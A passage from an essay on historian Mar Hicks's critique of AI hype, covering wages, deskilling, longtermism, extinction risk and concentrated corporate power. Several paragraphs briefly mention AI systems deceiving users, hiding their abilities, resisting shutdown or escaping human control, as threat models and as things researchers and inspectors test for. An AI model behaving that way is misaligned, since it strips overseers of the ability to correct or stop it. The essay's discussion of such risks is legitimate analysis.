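Other critics of the AI industry think this approach focuses on the wrong questions. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something when it can't. Calling a claim hype therefore makes a technical point, but they think the important questions are political. Their example is the US State Department, which used AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of people whose speech it disliked. The software flagged some of the wrong people, but if the aim was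 to frighten foreigners into silence, the mistakes helped, because nobody could be sure of being safe.

Blix and Glimmer's argument about wages is the most relevant to Hicks. The claim that AI will replace programmers is an advertisement to investors and a threat to programmers, and Blix and Glimmer compare the threat to the meetings where employers warn staff against joining a union. It can lower pay even if the software does worse work, because companies often accept lower quality at a much lower price. This is how cheap furniture and fast fashion took over their markets. A company might have one licensed therapist watch ten chat windows at once, or train programmers to write prompts for a few weeks and then pay them as unskilled labour.

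Hicks had already said much of this. Their 2023 remark about power is a political claim, and in their essay, Widder and Hicks warn that an empty threat can hold down wages. The objection applies mainly to the part of the essay about the bubble, which relies on investors' disappointment and the models' failures. Readers who accepted that part might have expected the trouble to pass once the tools disappointed everyone, and then had little to say when the tools improved. Improvement doesn't weaken Blix and Glimmer's own argument, since a better substitute threatens wages more. But they assume that AI mostly substitutes for workers. Where it makes skilled people more productive and employers want more of what those people produce, wages could rise instead.

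Hicks's account is closest to theirs on deskilling. The introduction to Fast Company's interview *Historian Mar Hicks on why nothing about AI is inevitable* (2025), in the magazine's words rather than Hicks's, presents the claims about AI and work as marketing that ultimately deskills jobs and pushes out knowledgeable workers, "leaving brittle infrastructure behind". The British operators kept their skills while their status fell, whereas with AI, workers may lose their skills or never acquire them. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, raises the same possibility, warning that gains from AI may erode what organisations are able to do.

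The likely victims also resemble the women in Hicks's book. In *What Deindustrialization Did to Men, AI May Do to Women*, Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution writes that the American jobs most exposed to automation include millions of clerical and customer-service posts held by women with a high-school education. She fears that AI could do to them what the loss of factory work did to men with similar schooling. This would be worse than the machine grades in one respect, because the British government underpaid its women operators but still needed them to run the machines.

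## Existential risk and longtermism: what Hicks has said and what the history implies

Hicks's complaints about AI concern wages, emissions and power at work. Other people fear that AI could escape human control and kill everyone. Hicks has made no widely reported statement on human extinction or longtermism, but may have discussed either subject in one of their dozens of podcast and radio interviews.

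Widder and Hicks don't discuss extinction or longtermism in their 2024 essay, and Hicks doesn't in the two interviews with the UVA School of Data Science. One of the essay's notes cites an article by Jenna Burrell on AI and the "ever-receding horizon" of the future, but only to support the point that past technologies were not inevitable. Hicks may have come closer to these subjects in an episode of The Good Robot, a podcast about gender and technology, which AIhub featured in August 2023 (*The Good Robot Podcast*). The topics in the episode's listing, *Mar Hicks on the Unexpected History of Computing*, include how techno-utopianism can stop people from building better technologies and when looking to the past doesn't help.

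Hicks has thought about catastrophe, having taught a course called "Disasters" six times between 2012 and 2020, according to their University of Virginia page. But their views on extinction have to be inferred from their work on other subjects. Émile Torres, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender have attacked longtermism or the people who warn of extinction, but nothing in Hicks's published work commits Hicks to those views.

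### The longtermist argument

Longtermists argue that people who will live in the future matter morally, just as people in distant countries do. They also argue that there may be very many of these people, because humanity could last for millions of years, and that what we do now can affect whether they exist and how well they live. If they are right on all three points, preventing extinction is among the most important things anyone can do, since extinction would kill everyone alive and rule out every later generation.

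The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is a change in probability of 10⁻²⁰ and a benefit of 10²⁰ lives, which implies an expected future population of about 10⁴⁰. The historian Roland Wenzlhuemer quotes the passage in an essay for global dis:connect, a research centre in Munich, and objects that this arithmetic makes every attempt to help people today look insignificant.

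The totals depend on assumptions that longtermists' critics dispute. In Bio(un)ethical's *David Thorstad*, the philosopher discusses population dynamics as one source of overestimates. People may choose to have few children even if there is room for many more. The totals are also enormous only if the risk of extinction falls almost to zero and stays there. If every century carried a 20 per cent risk, humanity could expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing the risk for this century alone would add only one.

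The fear that AI could cause extinction doesn't depend on this arithmetic, because the death of everyone now alive would be bad enough. Torres, an intellectual historian, shares this fear but rejects longtermism. Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023) introduces Torres as a prominent critic of longtermism. Torres has also warned in the Washington Post that an AI far more intelligent than humans could wipe us out, as Tangermann reports in *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*.

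The academic study of existential risk is also broader than longtermism. Beard and Torres divide it into three waves in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, and only the second grew out of longtermism. The first came from transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits. A good objection to longtermism may therefore have no bearing on the question of AI and extinction.

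### Who gains from talk of vast power

In the 2023 interview, Hicks said that marketing presents each new technology "almost like a secular savior", and that people who don't know the history are more likely to accept it uncritically. Hicks was talking about promises, but the remark could apply to threats too, since an investor who hears that a machine could end the world may conclude that it must be very powerful.

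Luke Fernandez, who writes about the history of technology, gives an older example in Salon's *From “holy hype” to AI sentience*. Samuel Morse opened the first American telegraph line with the message "What hath God wrought", and a congressman who had invested in the telegraph credited it with "almost super human agency". Both men stood to profit from the telegraph. Fernandez thinks talk of AI as an autonomous being similarly draws attention away from the companies that own it.

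Other writers make the charge directly. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says claims about AI's transformative effects are central to the companies' pitch for investment. In a Noema essay covered by Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, digital humanities lecturer James O'Sullivan points out that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are building it. Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, calls longtermism an important source of ideology for the industry's elite. Karpf, in *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, accepts it as a thought experiment but asks who is promoting it as a social movement, and why.

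These are good reasons to be suspicious, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary. Morse had a financial interest in the telegraph, but it still changed the world. Criticism of longtermism's origins has a similar limit. *Noticing the skulls longtermism edition*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, who use evidence and reason to try to do as much good as possible, accepts as "indisputable" that the effort to avoid extinction can be tied to racist or eugenic precedents. That history is a reason to ask whose future the movement has in mind, but it doesn't show whether a particular AI system is safe.

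Fear is also a risky way to sell a product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has claimed that such technology is inevitable. A 2025 Guardian article replying to him notes that vivid fears of catastrophe led to heavy regulation of nuclear power and to outright bans. It adds that no one has cloned a human being, though this has been technically possible for over a decade. Hicks could use both cases against the inevitability claim, but they also count against the idea that frightening talk reliably helps an industry.

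Not all the warnings come from people with something to sell. Torres is a critic of the industry, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. By October 2026, according to Hedges (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, Silicon Valley's dominant players were also beginning to call publicly for a slowdown. Hedges is hostile to these companies and thinks their owners are a greater danger than the technology. The calls don't prove good faith, since a leading company might welcome a slowdown that held back its rivals, but they are hard to explain as an attempt to win customers.

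### Whether the past is a guide

Hicks also said in 2023 that most creators of technology are "very committed to an ahistorical framework", because ignoring what came before makes it easier to do what they want. This is a reason to be wary of anyone who says that AI is too new for history to matter. Earlier predictions of doom seem to support this. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as things that people expected to destroy civilisation, but none has done so.

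Palladium accepts that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning. The record is also less reassuring than it looks, since no historian could survive to write about an extinction, and people have prevented some disasters. Discussing Y2K, Hicks said that things won't work out "unless we've fixed them", which someone who fears extinction could quote in favour of strict precautions.

The bigger difficulty is that Hicks writes mostly about machines that did roughly what their owners wanted. Officials and programmers arranged for the British pensions computer to set trans people's accounts aside. People who warn of extinction worry that AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended and that nobody will be able to stop them. The history of pension and payroll computers contains no such case, so it can't show how likely one is. Today's AI agents are still a long way from escaping control,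 but they can already carry out long tasks with little supervision, which makes them very different from punched-card machines.

Fernandez sees the same weakness in criticism of AI hype generally, which he says is "itself overhyped". Taken too far, it reduces technology to a tool that people use for their own ends. He prefers the lesson of *Frankenstein*, in which the inventor loses control of his creature because he abandons it instead of caring for it and teaching it limits. This fits well with Hicks's argument, in work on COBOL, that state computer systems failed because their maintenance had been neglected for years.

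In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, not as disputes over material facts. This explains why a list of failed prophecies persuades some people and not others. But it understates how much people can find out. Researchers can test whether an AI system deceives its users or resists being switched off, and the results should matter more than any historical analogy.

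### Wishful worries and present harms

Fernandez credits the historian David Brock with the phrase "wishful worries", which describes fantasising about an injustice that AI might cause in the future instead of dealing with the harm it does now. Hicks's book contains a similar case. British ministers in the 1960s looked forward to a computerised economy while their own departments underpaid and drove out the women who ran the computers. The ministers were hopeful rather than worried, but their attention to the future did not help their existing staff.

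Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make a much harsher version of the complaint. According to KQED, their book *The AI Con* divides much of the debate between "boosters", who expect AI to bring utopia, and "doomers", who expect collapse and extinction. In a November 2026 episode listing for their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, they accuse leading Democrats of moving closer to the technology industry and to "'AI safety' grifters" just after voters had rejected AI's boosters.

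Politicians have noticed the warnings about extinction. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the president of the European Commission repeated it in a speech that September. Later that year Senator Chuck Schumer opened a meeting on AI by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

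It is harder to show that this attention came at the expense of anything else. Civil rights groups were also at Schumer's meeting, and in 2024 the European Union passed an AI law that deals largely with present uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Data on funding and internet searches also show little sign that concern about extinction has crowded out concern about existing harms. Concern about one can make people more interested in the other, because both raise the question of what AI companies should be allowed to do. Distraction could still happen in particular cases, such as when a legislator has time for only one bill, but critics who say it is happening in general need evidence of what was lost.

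Calling fears of extinction "wishful worries" also assumes that the danger is remote. Some people with these fears expect very powerful AI within years and regard it as a threat to themselves and their children. They may be wrong about the date, in which case the way to answer them is to dispute the forecast.

### Concentrated power

People who worry about extinction and people who worry about wages both have reason to fear a few companies that nobody else can check. According to Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, the historian Jill Lepore approaches the usual story of a robot apocalypse by asking how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them. She also connects today's technology leaders to the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century, which wanted engineers to run society. Hicks raised a similar worry after the 2024 conference, when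 they praised a paper on Soviet cybernetics and said that Americans might be "silently buying into technocratic ideals".

The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* warns that accepting the industry's plans as inevitable would disenfranchise much of the public, whether or not the technology works well. Someone who expects AI to work extremely well can agree, since AI companies would then have even more power.

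Hicks's work on path dependence may be their most useful contribution here, though they have not applied it to extinction. If an AI system turned out to be dangerous, an organisation that depended on it for everyday work would be slow to switch it off. Widder and Hicks describe early criticism as an opportunity to change a technology before its design is settled, with a "small and sometimes unlikely" chance of rejecting it altogether. Anyone who wants to be able to stop a dangerous AI system shares their interest in keeping rejection possible.

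Both groups can therefore support outside inspection of AI companies, but they would want inspectors to look for different things. People worried about workers would ask whether a hiring program treats applicants fairly and what happens to the people it replaces, while those worried about extinction would ask whether a model hides its abilities or tries to avoid shutdown. The two groups might also disagree about the remedy. Restricting the most advanced AI to a few closely guarded laboratories could make it easier to control but would give those laboratories the kind of power that Hicks distrusts.
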